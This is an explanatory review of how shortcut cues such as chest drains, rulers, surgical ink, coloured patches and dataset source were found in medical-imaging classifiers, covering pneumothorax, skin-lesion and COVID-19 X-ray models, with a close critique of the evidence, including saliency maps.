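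Inspecting the images deserves the credit for identifying chest drains as the cue, although the paper on hidden stratification credits error auditing. In that audit, a radiologist reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. But the sentence describing this cites Oakden-Rayner's image review, which had been public as a preprint since July 2019, two months before the paper. She was very probably already looking for drains when she audited the errors. The audit linked the drains to the model's mistakes. An auditor who knew nothing about the drains might also have noticed the pattern, but this study can't show that.

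To test clustering, the team used a standard program to divide the pneumothorax cases into two to five groups based on the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. The same procedure failed on the arm and shoulder X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Even with the drains, the team could recognise the right answer because they already knew it. A user without drain labels would have had to look at both groups and spot the difference.

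### Why another hospital's images may not reveal it

Because hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, this shortcut can carry over to a new hospital, as Zech wrote of portable X-rays in *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) measured how drains affect model performance. They trained models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,314 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and tested them on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test set contained 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The team varied only whether the patients with a pneumothorax had drains. The table shows the results for the largest training set, which had 24,000 images.

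| Test images | Half with drains | All with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (internal) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ChestX-ray14 (external) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The AUC fell at the new hospital, but much less for patients with drains (0.04) than for those without (0.11). If 80% of the pneumothorax cases at both hospitals had drains, the overall AUC would fall only from 0.83 to 0.78, and developers could easily attribute that to different machines or patients. The external test reveals the problem only if someone already suspects the drains and separates the cases by whether patients had one.

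These results also provide limited evidence about the effect of bad labels. The correction above would shrink the gap on ChestX-ray14 from 0.16 to about 0.06. The gap also appeared in both collections at every training set size from 4,000 to 24,000 images, so adding more data of the same kind didn't remove it. However, these test sets left out patients who had a drain without a pneumothorax, so they can't show whether a drain alone raises a model's score.

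### Counting drains without radiologists

Once a radiologist had realised what the drains meant, non-experts could label them. For the CheXpert study, two data science students with no experience of medical imaging learned what drains look like from published guides. They labelled images separately and discussed their disagreements until they had 300 pneumothorax cases with drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 3,543 ChestX-ray14 images, again with two annotators who had no medical background. A network trained on their labels detected drains with an AUC of 0.92 against the annotators' own labels and 0.90 against a radiologist's. The annotators put considerable effort into reading medical literature, and the team warns that paid crowdworkers might not do as well.

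Researchers now use such labels to train programs that label whole collections. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), trained on the labels from Cheplygina and colleagues, found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a detector on the students' CheXpert labels, but it reached an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study discarded every image for which the detector's prediction was uncertain. Each step away from the radiologist makes the labels cheaper but adds errors that will carry over into later studies of the shortcut.

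Once a cue is known, developers can also include it in routine tests. Seah (2021) evaluated a commercial chest X-ray system on subgroups that included patients with and without a drain. But people who download the images may not learn of the discovery, because blog posts, papers and extra labels are published separately from the collection. To address this, *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Zając and colleagues, 2025) introduces a living review, a survey that is continually updated. Its searchable database links each dataset to later findings about it, called "research artifacts". The review could save a new team from rediscovering the drains, but it can only list problems that somebody has already found.

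### What inspection can miss

Looking at images takes much less work than building a collection, requires no model, and can turn up problems that nobody had thought to test for. Whether it works depends heavily on how common the cue is. If a cue appears in 1% of a class's images, an inspector who looks at 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of seeing no example of it. For a cue as common as the drains, that chance is practically zero, but the inspector still has to recognise the cue as a pattern. Zech's team had already looked through hundreds of Mount Sinai X-rays when a network's perfect score led them to notice how the two departments' images differed.

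Radiologists also need to inspect images without the disease, because a cue is useful to a model only if it is rarer in those images. Oakden-Rayner's review gives the share of pneumothorax cases with drains but not the share among other patients, some of whom would have had drains for fluid around the lungs.

Larger inspections are possible but laborious. In *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (2024), researchers labelled 22,012 breast X-rays by hand, from a collection of 398,458, for skin markers, implants and other objects. They found circular skin markers in more than a fifth of the images they labelled. The collection's own tag for images taken with special compression equipment missed many of those images.

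Other differences are easier to find in the image records than in the images themselves. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* describes a collection of retinal photographs from several sources in which nearly every image of diabetic eye disease was 1,024 pixels wide and nearly all the rest were 512. Width alone was enough to classify 11,221 of the 11,223 images correctly as diabetic or not. Someone viewing the photographs at the same size on a screen could easily miss this. Developers usually resize images before training, which removes the difference in width but may leave differences in sharpness that a network can detect. Some differences appear in neither the images nor the records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that models can fail on subgroups defined by properties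 of the image signal that hospitals never record.

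## How were the ruler and ink shortcuts in skin-cancer models found?

People who knew how dermatologists photograph skin suspected that models were using rulers and surgical ink as shortcuts before anyone published a test for either. The ruler is the more famous case, but the Stanford researchers who reported it described only an impression and gave no figures. Later accounts presented that impression as a discovery made with saliency maps. The ink shortcut is much better documented because a German team photographed the same moles with and without ink and compared the model's scores.

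### What the Stanford team reported

In February 2017 a Stanford group published a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions about as well as dermatologists. According to Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, the group had gathered nearly 130,000 images from the internet and Stanford's databases, and had asked 21 dermatologists to judge 300 images for comparison. The photographs were taken from many distances and angles, and some included a ruler.

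Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist in the group, described the problem to The Daily Beast later that year. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so a lesion photographed beside a ruler was more likely to be cancer, and the network was more likely to classify it as cancer. He gave Dermatology Times the same explanation in 2018. Researchers usually cite a three-page commentary published that October, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, in which Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) wrote that they had "noted that the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". They mentioned it as one example of why developers must prepare for photographs that vary in angle, lighting, sharpness and pen markings. They didn't say how many images had rulers or how much the scores differed, and they described no experiment.

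The observation as they worded it doesn't demonstrate a shortcut. If, hypothetically, 60% of the lesions photographed with a ruler were malignant and 20% of those without, a model that diagnosed every lesion correctly from the skin alone would call 60% of the ruler images malignant and 20% of the others. It would be "more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant" without using the ruler. To show that the ruler mattered, the team would have had to compare benign lesions with and without rulers, or add a ruler to a photograph and see whether the score rose. They may have done something like this informally, since Novoa spoke of the ruler as a bias that the network had learned. But in print they said only that they suspected a shortcut and that the ruler was the likely cue.

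None of the three accounts describes how the team noticed the pattern, and none mentions a heat map. All three attribute the pattern to the make-up of the dataset, and Novoa also draws on how dermatologists work. These explanations would fit a dermatologist having found it by looking through the images or the network's mistakes.

### How the story acquired a saliency map

In *AI and the ruler*, the blogger Alex (2023) quotes a later retelling of the story, in which "a closer examination of the model's saliency methods revealed" that a ruler was "the single most influential thing" the model looked for. Alex traced the story back to the commentary by Narla and colleagues, which supports neither the claim about saliency methods nor the claim about the ruler's influence. The retelling also says that medical images of cancerous lesions routinely include a ruler, whereas the commentary says only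 that images with rulers were more likely to be malignant.

Other retellings added different details. Physics World's *deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reported that a network trained to diagnose malignant lesions "was discovered to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler", which suggests the network did little else. Kreit, recommending Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* in *Futurist Book Reviews*, wrote that the researchers "had to amend their findings" a year after the original study because the network frequently misdiagnosed moles photographed with a ruler. But the ruler passage in the commentary amends no result and gives no rate of misdiagnosis, and Novoa had already told a journalist about the rulers the year the study appeared.

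It isn't clear who first added saliency maps to the story. That person may have assumed that such a shortcut could only be found by looking inside the network. As a result, saliency maps get credit for the discovery, though there is no sign that anyone used them to make it.

A heat map highlighting a ruler would also have been weaker evidence than the retelling implies. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) displayed a skin-lesion network's feature maps, which show where in an image each of its learned pattern detectors responds. Many detectors responded to things a dermatologist would look at, such as the lesion's border or dark areas within it, but some responded strongly to rulers, reflections or the gel that doctors put on the skin. This proves that the network could detect a ruler, but not that the ruler affected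 the diagnosis.

Maps meant to show what influenced the diagnosis can also mislead. *CAMEO* (2026) applied Grad-CAM++, a popular method for making such maps, to HAM10000, a public collection of close-up skin images, and found that it consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner. The paper attributes this to the method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. If that is right, Grad-CAM++ could highlight the ruler whether or not the model relied on it, and an investigator who trusted the map might report a shortcut that doesn't exist.

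### Pasting rulers onto photographs

Adding a ruler to an image tests the suspicion much more directly. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did this in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, using Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial system for recognising melanoma that was trained on more than 150,000 images. They started with dermoscopic images, close-ups made through a special magnifier, of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They then digitally added scale bars, the small printed rulers that appear in such images, in six designs from different manufacturers. With the originals, this made seven versions of each of the 130 images, or 910 in total.

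Without a scale bar, the system correctly identified 87.0% of melanomas (sensitivity) and 87.9% of benign moles (specificity). Four of the six scale bar designs reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the system classified every benign mole as a melanoma. None of the designs significantly changed sensitivity.

The AUC was 0.953 without a bar and fell significantly for only two designs, to 0.848 for one and to 0.520 for the other, at which point the system could hardly tell moles from melanomas. At least two of the designs that ruined specificity therefore caused no significant loss of AUC. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A bar that raised every score by the same amount would not change that order, but it would push many moles over a fixed threshold. A team that compared only AUCs could have missed a fault that would send many healthy people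 for unnecessary treatment.

Two of the six ruler designs had no significant effect on specificity, so the network must have been responding to something particular about the others, such as their shape, thickness or position, rather than to rulers in general.

A second test found that adding rulers to images had almost no effect on the output of two melanoma models. The supplement to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a study in Nature Communications, describes a new model, trained with the help of dermatologists' explanations, and an ordinary baseline. The researchers chose two rulers common in their training images and superimposed each on all 196 test images. The baseline's output changed by an average of 0.006 for the first ruler and 0.032 for the second. The new model's output changed by an average of 0.001 for the first and 0.018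 for the second.

These changes are small whether the outputs are probabilities or logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities. If they are probabilities, the larger baseline figure is a shift of about three percentage points. If they are logits, as the supplement's description of the graph states, a change of 0.032 moves the probability by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers averaged the size of the changes and ignored their direction, so the figures can't show whether the rulers pushed scores towards melanoma. An average could also hide a few large jumps.

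Neither team tested the Stanford network. The two tests suggest that reliance on rulers varies a great deal between models and between rulers, so they can't establish years later what Narla and colleagues had seen.

### Photographing the same moles with and without ink

Doctors mark skin before surgery with gentian violet, a purple dye. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a study of ways to make melanoma models ignore cues such as ink, notes that some dermatologists use skin markings as a visual aid. If a dermatologist marks mostly suspicious lesions and then photographs them, ink will predict cancer in those photographs.

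Winkler, Fink and colleagues took the hypothesis for *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) from this clinical routine. Their study consisted of applying ink to skin, so they had to suspect ink before they could design it. They ran it from August to November 2018, and so started before the Stanford commentary appeared but after Novoa had spoken publicly about rulers.

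They tested a network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The lesions were again 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They photographed each lesion with and without gentian violet ink on the skin, then made a third set by cropping the images closely around the lesion to remove the ink. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

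| Images of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove ink | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled false alarms. It also raised the scores of melanomas, enough for the network to detect one it had missed without ink.

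The design matters more than the size of the effect because each lesion served as its own comparison. The patient, the mole and the correct diagnosis were the same in both photographs, so none of them could explain why the score rose. If the researchers had instead compared moles that doctors had happened to mark with unmarked ones, the marked moles would probably have looked more suspicious, and a good model should give suspicious moles higher scores. Small differences in angle, focus or pressure on the skin could have changed some scores, but they should raise about as many as they lower, so they are very unlikely to explain why the network mistook 41 more moles for melanomas. The experiment therefore confirms that ink causes false alarms in this network. Causation had not been clearly shown for the hospital shortcut or the chest drains.

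The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. Specificity rose to 97%, with 3 false alarms, compared with about 84% and 17 false alarms for the unmarked images. Removing the ink alone should only have returned specificity to the unmarked level. Cropping also removes surrounding skin, hair and anything else near the edge, and it makes the lesion larger in the picture. Either change might have helped the network. Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the ink.

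The AUC fell by only 0.047, again too little to reflect the size of the problem, because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, and most melanomas still scored higher than most moles. But the study inked either all of the lesions or none, while in a clinic only some patients have ink. If doctors inked mainly the melanomas, the ink could even raise the AUC, as the marker did at Hospital A in the invented example.

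The team also made heat maps, using a simple method that estimates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the model's output. The maps illustrated the link between the blue markings and the false alarms, which the before-and-after scores had already established.

The experiment couldn't show why the network responded to ink. The researchers suggest that markings "may have" been more common among the melanomas in the training images, which would make the ink a shortcut in the strict sense, but they report no count of inked training images. The network might instead have confused the ink with a blue-white veil over part of a lesion, a sign of melanoma on the seven-point checklist that dermatologists use. A network that had correctly learned to look for blue areas might mistake blue-violet ink for this veil, even if few of its training images contained ink. The false alarm would be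 the same for the patient, but the remedy might differ. Balancing the ink between moles and melanomas would remove a learned link, whereas a network that had confused ink with a veil would need training on enough inked moles to learn the difference.

### Coloured patches that meant "benign"

Rulers and ink push a model towards a diagnosis of cancer, but coloured patches push it away from one. The ISIC archive, a public collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, includes many photographs with a round, brightly coloured patch or plaster beside the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images from the archive. About half of the benign images had a patch, and none of the malignant ones did.

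The paper doesn't say who first noticed the patches. They are large and vivid and appear in thousands of images, so anyone browsing the collection would have seen them. They would also have had to compare the benign images with the malignant ones to realise what the patches meant. Rieger and colleagues needed to know this before they started, because they wanted to stop a network from using the patches. They wrote a program that divided each image into segments and picked out those whose colour was very different from pale skin. Their training method then penalised the network whenever a patch contributed to its answer.

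They showed heat maps in which an ordinary network gave weight to the patches and the penalised network gave them less. They concluded from these that the ordinary network used a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. The scores are less clear. The first two columns below are theirs, and the last is derived from them. If half of the benign images have patches, the AUC on all images is the average of the AUCs for benign images with and without patches.

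| Network | AUC, all test images | AUC, images without patches | Implied AUC, patched benign images against cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.87 | about 0.99 |
| Trained only on images without patches | 0.93 | 0.88 | about 0.98 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.94 | 0.89 | about 0.99 |

A rule that used only the patches would have an AUC of 0.75, so they gave the network an excellent opportunity for a shortcut, but these scores give little evidence that it depended on them. The ordinary network in the top row did much better when the benign lesions had patches, but the network in the second row, which had never seen a patch in training, did almost as well on the same images. Most of the advantage must therefore have another source. For example, the patched images might come from a clinic or a group of patients whose moles were easy to recognise as harmless. Removing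 the patched images from training raised the AUC on the other images by just 0.01.

The network might still depend on the patches in the most dangerous case, a melanoma with a patch beside it, which it might dismiss as benign. The collection contained no such image, so no internal test could include one. Rieger and colleagues could have tested this by pasting patches onto the malignant images, much as Winkler's team did with scale bars, but they reported results only on the unaltered images.

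### Training on images with the lesion removed

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of shortcuts without first choosing a specific cue, such as rulers, ink or patches. They suspected shortcuts because of earlier research rather than anything a model had done. Researchers had found biases even in very large collections of everyday photographs, and Bissoto and colleagues thought it naive to expect none in the much smaller skin collections. A published list of visible artefacts, including dark corners, ink, gel bubbles, colour charts, ruler marks and hair, gave them further reason for concern.

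They removed medical information from the images step by step and trained a new network at each step. First they blacked out the lesion but kept its outline, so the network could still use the shape. Next they covered the outline with a black rectangle. The rectangle's size still depended on the lesion's size, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so in the third version they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They applied the same changes to the training and test images. They used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from ISIC. They also trained networks on ISIC and tested them on the Atlas.

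The networks could still classify images in which the lesion was hidden. One reached an AUC of 0.774 with a rectangle covering the lesion. Removing the lesion made no difference to the results on the cases that the Atlas's compilers had rated hardest to diagnose, which suggests that the network had never learned to diagnose those cases from the lesion itself.

Bissoto and colleagues compared the results with an AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in another study, and called it disturbing that a network given images without lesions did better. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the dermatologists had judged 100 images from ISIC, while many of the network's results came from the Atlas, whose cases are easier. Bissoto and colleagues themselves found that the seven-point checklist reached an AUC of 0.917 on the Atlas, and concluded that the Atlas's compilers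 had probably picked clear examples for teaching. A fairer standard is 0.5, the score for guessing, which the networks also beat.

Even with the rectangles in place, the images contained some medical information that was not an artefact of how they were taken, which limits what can be concluded from the result. The team used a larger rectangle for lesions too big for the standard one, so the very largest lesions could still be recognised by size. The visible skin can also be informative, because pale skin burns more easily and sunburn raises the risk of skin cancer.

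The second limit is more important. Training a network only on backgrounds shows that they contain information a network can use, but a network trained on whole images might rely on the lesion and largely ignore the background. Testing this would require taking a network trained on ordinary images and changing only the background in the images it is given. Researchers later used the same approach on chest X-rays by removing the lungs, which raises the same question.

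The experiment also couldn't show which parts of the background were useful, because covering the lesion doesn't separate one artefact from another. *CAMEO* describes Bissoto's result as "implicating rulers, ink markings, hair and frame borders", but that list resembles the artefacts that Bissoto and colleagues suspected beforehand. Identifying the cues takes further work, such as a later audit that used generated counterfactual images to examine skin classifiers.

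Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, doubted the result because the rectangles ignored the shape of the lesion, an important clue for dermatologists. They trained a network on images in which masks covered the lesions but kept their shape. It did no better than networks trained on images without any clinically meaningful information. Bissoto and colleagues had similarly found that scores didn't improve when they gave a network extra maps of the features dermatologists look for, such as streaks and pigment networks. These results are consistent with networks that rely heavily on information outside the lesion, though they could also mean that the datasets were too small for a network to learn how useful the extra information was.

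## What exposed the COVID-19 X-ray models?

During 2020, researchers published hundreds of models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, many with reported accuracies above 90%. Most developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their non-COVID images from elsewhere, so a model could score well just by recognising the source. The risk was clear from the dataset descriptions, and several teams warned of it within weeks. Experiments then showed that networks do take this shortcut. Working out which features revealed an image's source was much harder, and in one study heat maps highlighted the wrong ones.

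### Infected adults and healthy children

No public collection of COVID-19 X-rays existed when the pandemic began. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) announced one that March, using images that were already public to protect patients' confidentiality. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) traced its contents to journal articles and websites where doctors share cases. By August it held about 650 images, of which 450 showed COVID-19 and only 20 had no abnormal findings. Anyone who wanted to train a model to distinguish infected patients from healthy ones had to get X-rays of healthy patients elsewhere.

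Many studies used a set of more than 5,000 X-rays from a women and children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. The patients were one to five years old, whereas the youngest patient in Cohen's collection was 20. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early study that combined 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 50 healthy ones from Guangzhou and reported 98% accuracy. Labeling every adult as infected and every child as healthy would have given about 100% accuracy.

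Developers also repackaged these sets under new names, which made the images' origins harder to see. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) took 134 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, 60 from 43 recent articles and 32 from the website Radiopaedia. Its database used X-rays of the Guangzhou children for comparison. Another compilation, COVIDx, supplied the training images for the well-known network COVID-Net. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two COVIDx entries with matching case notes, both for a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C, and these were probably the same patient counted twice.

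Some researchers spotted the problem by reading about the data. According to Maguolo and Nanni, a team that expanded COVIDx in the spring of 2020 added new images because the original healthy patients were children. Cohen had also helped show, in a preprint posted a month before the collection appeared, that X-ray models did consistently worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

*A free web service for fast COVID-19 classification of chest X-Ray images* (2020) mentions that the patients in one of its comparison sets were one to five years old, but still uses their scans. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that many developers had used the children's scans without realising it.

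### A test on patients from one hospital

Tartaglione, Barbano and colleagues first posted *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* in April 2020. They based their warning on how developers had built the datasets. If all the negative images come from a separate collection, a printed label, medical device or scanner setting common to that collection will separate the two classes.

The team could also test this with 447 X-rays from 386 patients whom a Turin hospital had screened for COVID-19 in the second half of March. Infected and uninfected patients had gone through the same radiology unit. The team added X-rays of children from Guangzhou to the uninfected group and trained a network on the mixture. On a test set with the same mixture, the network had a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 94% and an AUC of 0.97. On the Turin patients alone, sensitivity was still 88%, but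 specificity fell to 24% and the AUC to 0.66. The network flagged three quarters of the uninfected Turin patients as infected, so it had mostly learned to separate Turin from Guangzhou.

The paper lists half of the mixed test set's uninfected images as coming from Turin, which doesn't fit these results. If the network correctly classified only 24% of those, its specificity on the mixed set could not have exceeded 62%, even if it classified every child's image correctly. A specificity of 94% would require more than nine in ten of the uninfected images to be of children. The contrast between the two tests is still convincing, but the mixed test was probably easier than the paper indicates.

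Before training, the team had removed everything outside the lungs and evened out the contrast of the images. The network could therefore distinguish the two sources without printed text or markers.

### Blacking out the lungs

In a preprint posted later that April, Maguolo and Nanni took the opposite approach, hiding the lungs to test whether a network could still recognise the dataset. They scaled each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then placed a black square of up to 300 by 300 pixels over the centre. They trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple network, to identify which of four sources each image came from: Cohen's collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, the NIH collection, CheXpert, or the Guangzhou children. In another version, they also evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions, in case the network was relying on either.

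They then held out one comparison source at a time. With the lungs still hidden, they trained the network to separate Cohen's images from those in two of the other collections, then tested it on unseen images from Cohen's collection and the held-out collection.

| Comparison images | AUC for recognising the source, largest square | Same, with contrast and shape evened out | AUC for "COVID-19" when this source was held out |
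|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| CheXpert | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Guangzhou children | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 to 0.42 |

The two figures in the last cell come from different ways of dividing up Cohen's collection. The lower one comes from keeping each doctor's uploads together, as far as the records allowed, so that the network couldn't benefit from recognising a particular hospital.

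The first two columns of scores show that a network can identify an X-ray's source from its edges alone. As with the skin photographs that had their lesions covered, this doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images relies on the edges. But in most COVID-19 studies, a model could get the diagnosis right by recognising the source, so a high score was no evidence that it had learned anything about the disease. Maguolo and Nanni proposed that every study using Cohen's collection also report how well a network could identify the source without the lungs.

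With nearly all of the lungs hidden, a fair test should give about 0.5, so the last column should not be read as a failure to detect COVID-19. The NIH and CheXpert scores were above 0.5, so some of what the network had learned about the other sources still helped. The score for the children was below 0.5. Cohen's images came from hospitals all over the world and had no common look, while each of the other collections did. The network seems to have learned what the two familiar comparison collections looked like and labeled nearly everything else COVID-19. The Guangzhou images looked even less like those two collections than Cohen's did, so they got higher COVID-19 scores. A model that works this way would tend to raise false alarms at any new hospital.

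Maguolo and Nanni believed they were the first to address this problem for COVID-19, although they cite a preprint by Tartaglione and colleagues that had raised it earlier the same month. Maguolo and Nanni were apparently the first to measure it by hiding the lungs.

### The University of Washington audit

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee first posted their audit of COVID-19 models in 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2021. The university's Allen School and Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* give compatible accounts of the sequence, though both may just follow the paper's order.

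Because so few images of the new disease existed, the team suspected from the start that models would be prone to what they call worst-case confounding, where all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative ones from another. Janizek told the Allen School that the usual techniques for reducing a misleading association don't work when the association is perfect. The training data then has no infected patients from the negative source and no uninfected patients from the positive one, so the labels fit the source of the image as well as they fit the disease.

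An external test provided evidence for this suspicion. Developers had mostly published instructions rather than finished models, so the team built hundreds of versions of a typical model. These did well on internal tests, but according to the Allen School, their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. The size of the fall is hard to judge because the school's account doesn't include the scores or the proportion of infected patients. Models trained on data from a single region, which the researchers had expected to be safer, also lost accuracy on images from elsewhere.

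The team used saliency maps to investigate what the models were responding to, which neither the suspicion nor the external test could show. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted side markers, text, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. This gave the team a list of cues the models might be using. Janizek warned that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems became clear only after looking at many.

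The team next used image-translation networks, which redraw an X-ray from one class to resemble the other. The original models typically changed their answers on the redrawn images, so the redrawing must have altered something the models used. But redrawing can alter many things at once, including the lungs, so a changed answer doesn't show which alteration mattered.

Finally, the researchers swapped the written text between pairs of X-rays, one positive and one negative, and found that the models' performance depended on the text. This was the only step that changed one specific cue and left the lungs unchanged, so it is the best evidence that text was one of the shortcuts. Neither account gives the size of the change in performance. The team may not have needed the maps to think of text, since Zech and colleagues had drawn attention to side markers two years earlier.

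The team also found that performance varied little with the choice of network but a lot with the training data. This is consistent with the problem having started with how developers assembled the images.

### A suspicion that started with heat maps

One group says it did begin with saliency maps. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (2021), Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues describe training networks to detect pneumonia and noticing that the maps often highlighted areas without lung tissue. They write that this "made us suspect" the networks were using features unrelated to the disease. They also compared the images' grey-level distributions and saw that the backgrounds of diseased and healthy images differed in two of the three pneumonia datasets.

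They then ran a more precise version of the lung-removal test. They used a program to trace the outline of the lungs, removed the lungs in stages, and trained a new network at each stage. With the lungs completely removed, the AUC for pneumonia was still about 0.88 on the Spanish collection PadChest, 0.79 on a set of NIH images and 0.74 on CheXpert. The outline of the missing lungs might itself have revealed the disease, because pneumonia blurs the edges that the program uses to trace them. The team therefore repeated the PadChest test but covered the lungs with plain rectangles, and the results hardly changed.

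Each of these datasets came from a single institution, so a mixture of sources can't explain the scores. Some of the remaining information may be medical, such as tubes or the posture of a very sick patient. The team also combined 424 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 4,878 healthy ones from CheXpert, and removing the lungs from these images had little effect on the score.

The maps prompted this group's investigation, but Maguolo and Nanni, and Tartaglione and colleagues, had already published the general warning, and the group cites both papers. The later experiments show that the backgrounds were informative, but they do not show that the original networks relied on the areas the maps had highlighted.

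### Swapping the sources of the two classes

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) designed a test in which a model that relied on an image's source would do worse than guessing. They used two collections, BIMCV and COVIDx. BIMCV came from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain, and they kept only X-rays taken on the same day as a laboratory test for COVID-19. COVIDx took all its negative images from a set of NIH X-rays and its positive ones from five other repositories.

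The team then made two hybrid datasets, one with Valencia's infected patients and COVIDx's uninfected ones, and the other with COVIDx's infected patients and Valencia's uninfected ones. A network that detected COVID-19 should do reasonably well on both, but one that had learned to tell the sources apart on one hybrid would get the answers backwards on the other. Dhont and colleagues resized all the images and evened out their brightness and contrast. They trained four standard networks on each dataset and also tested the published COVID-Net, which was already trained on COVIDx. Each test set had 300 infected and 300 uninfected cases. The table gives the networks' sensitivity (called recall in the paper).

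| Training images | Internal test | Test on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia only | 59–71% | 57–72% |
| COVIDx only | 77–87% | 41–55% |
| Valencia infected, COVIDx uninfected | 98–100% | 42–80% (sources swapped) |
| COVIDx infected, Valencia uninfected | 84–94% | 4–8% (sources swapped) |

These networks were much more likely to flag an uninfected patient than an infected one. Their precision, the share of flagged patients who really were infected, implies that they flagged between about 17% and 45% of the uninfected patients. A sensitivity of 4% alone wouldn't show that they were worse than guessing, because a model that hardly ever flags anyone would have it too.

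The figures of 42–80% for the other swap are misleadingly high. Precision there was only 30–44%, which means that networks trained on infected patients from Valencia flagged about 95% or more of its uninfected patients as positive. When Valencia had instead supplied the uninfected patients in training, the networks called 92–96% of new images from its infected patients negative.

Scoring consistently below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance on an external test. To do so, a network must be using something whose link to the disease has reversed, and the team had swapped the sources. The swap therefore shows that the network used a shortcut without identifying the visual cue, but the team had to suspect the source before they could run this test.

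The networks trained only on Valencia's patients had the lowest internal scores but held up best on the other dataset. Their results are probably closer to what such models could really do. Maguolo and Nanni likewise mention a group that trained on 500 images it had collected itself and reported an AUC of 0.80, well below the near-perfect results common at the time.

### The heat maps and the text

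To find the cue, Dhont and colleagues made saliency maps by dividing each X-ray into segments and ranking them by their influence on the prediction. The top segments were often outside the lungs, and many covered areas where text or symbols can appear. Like Zech's maps in 2018, these maps suggested that the networks were using hospital labels.

To test whether text had inflated the scores on COVIDx, the team blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained the four standard networks. If it had, the scores should have fallen, but average sensitivity on the internal test stayed at 83%. On the Valencia images it rose only from about 50% to 57%, so most of the gap remained. Dhont and colleagues concluded that the networks recognised the source from differences in overall pixel intensity, such as contrast or noise, and not from text or symbols.

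On this reading, the maps pointed to the wrong cause because they can only show location, and contrast and noise are present throughout an image. A map of the top 10% of segments always highlights something, and here it often highlighted areas that could contain text. A developer who trusted the maps would have cropped out the labels, seen the same excellent internal scores, and believed that the model now relied on the lungs.

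The maps also did not distinguish good models from bad ones. The performance of networks trained only on Valencia's patients barely changed on the other dataset, even though their maps also highlighted areas outside the lungs. Networks with similar scores had very different maps.

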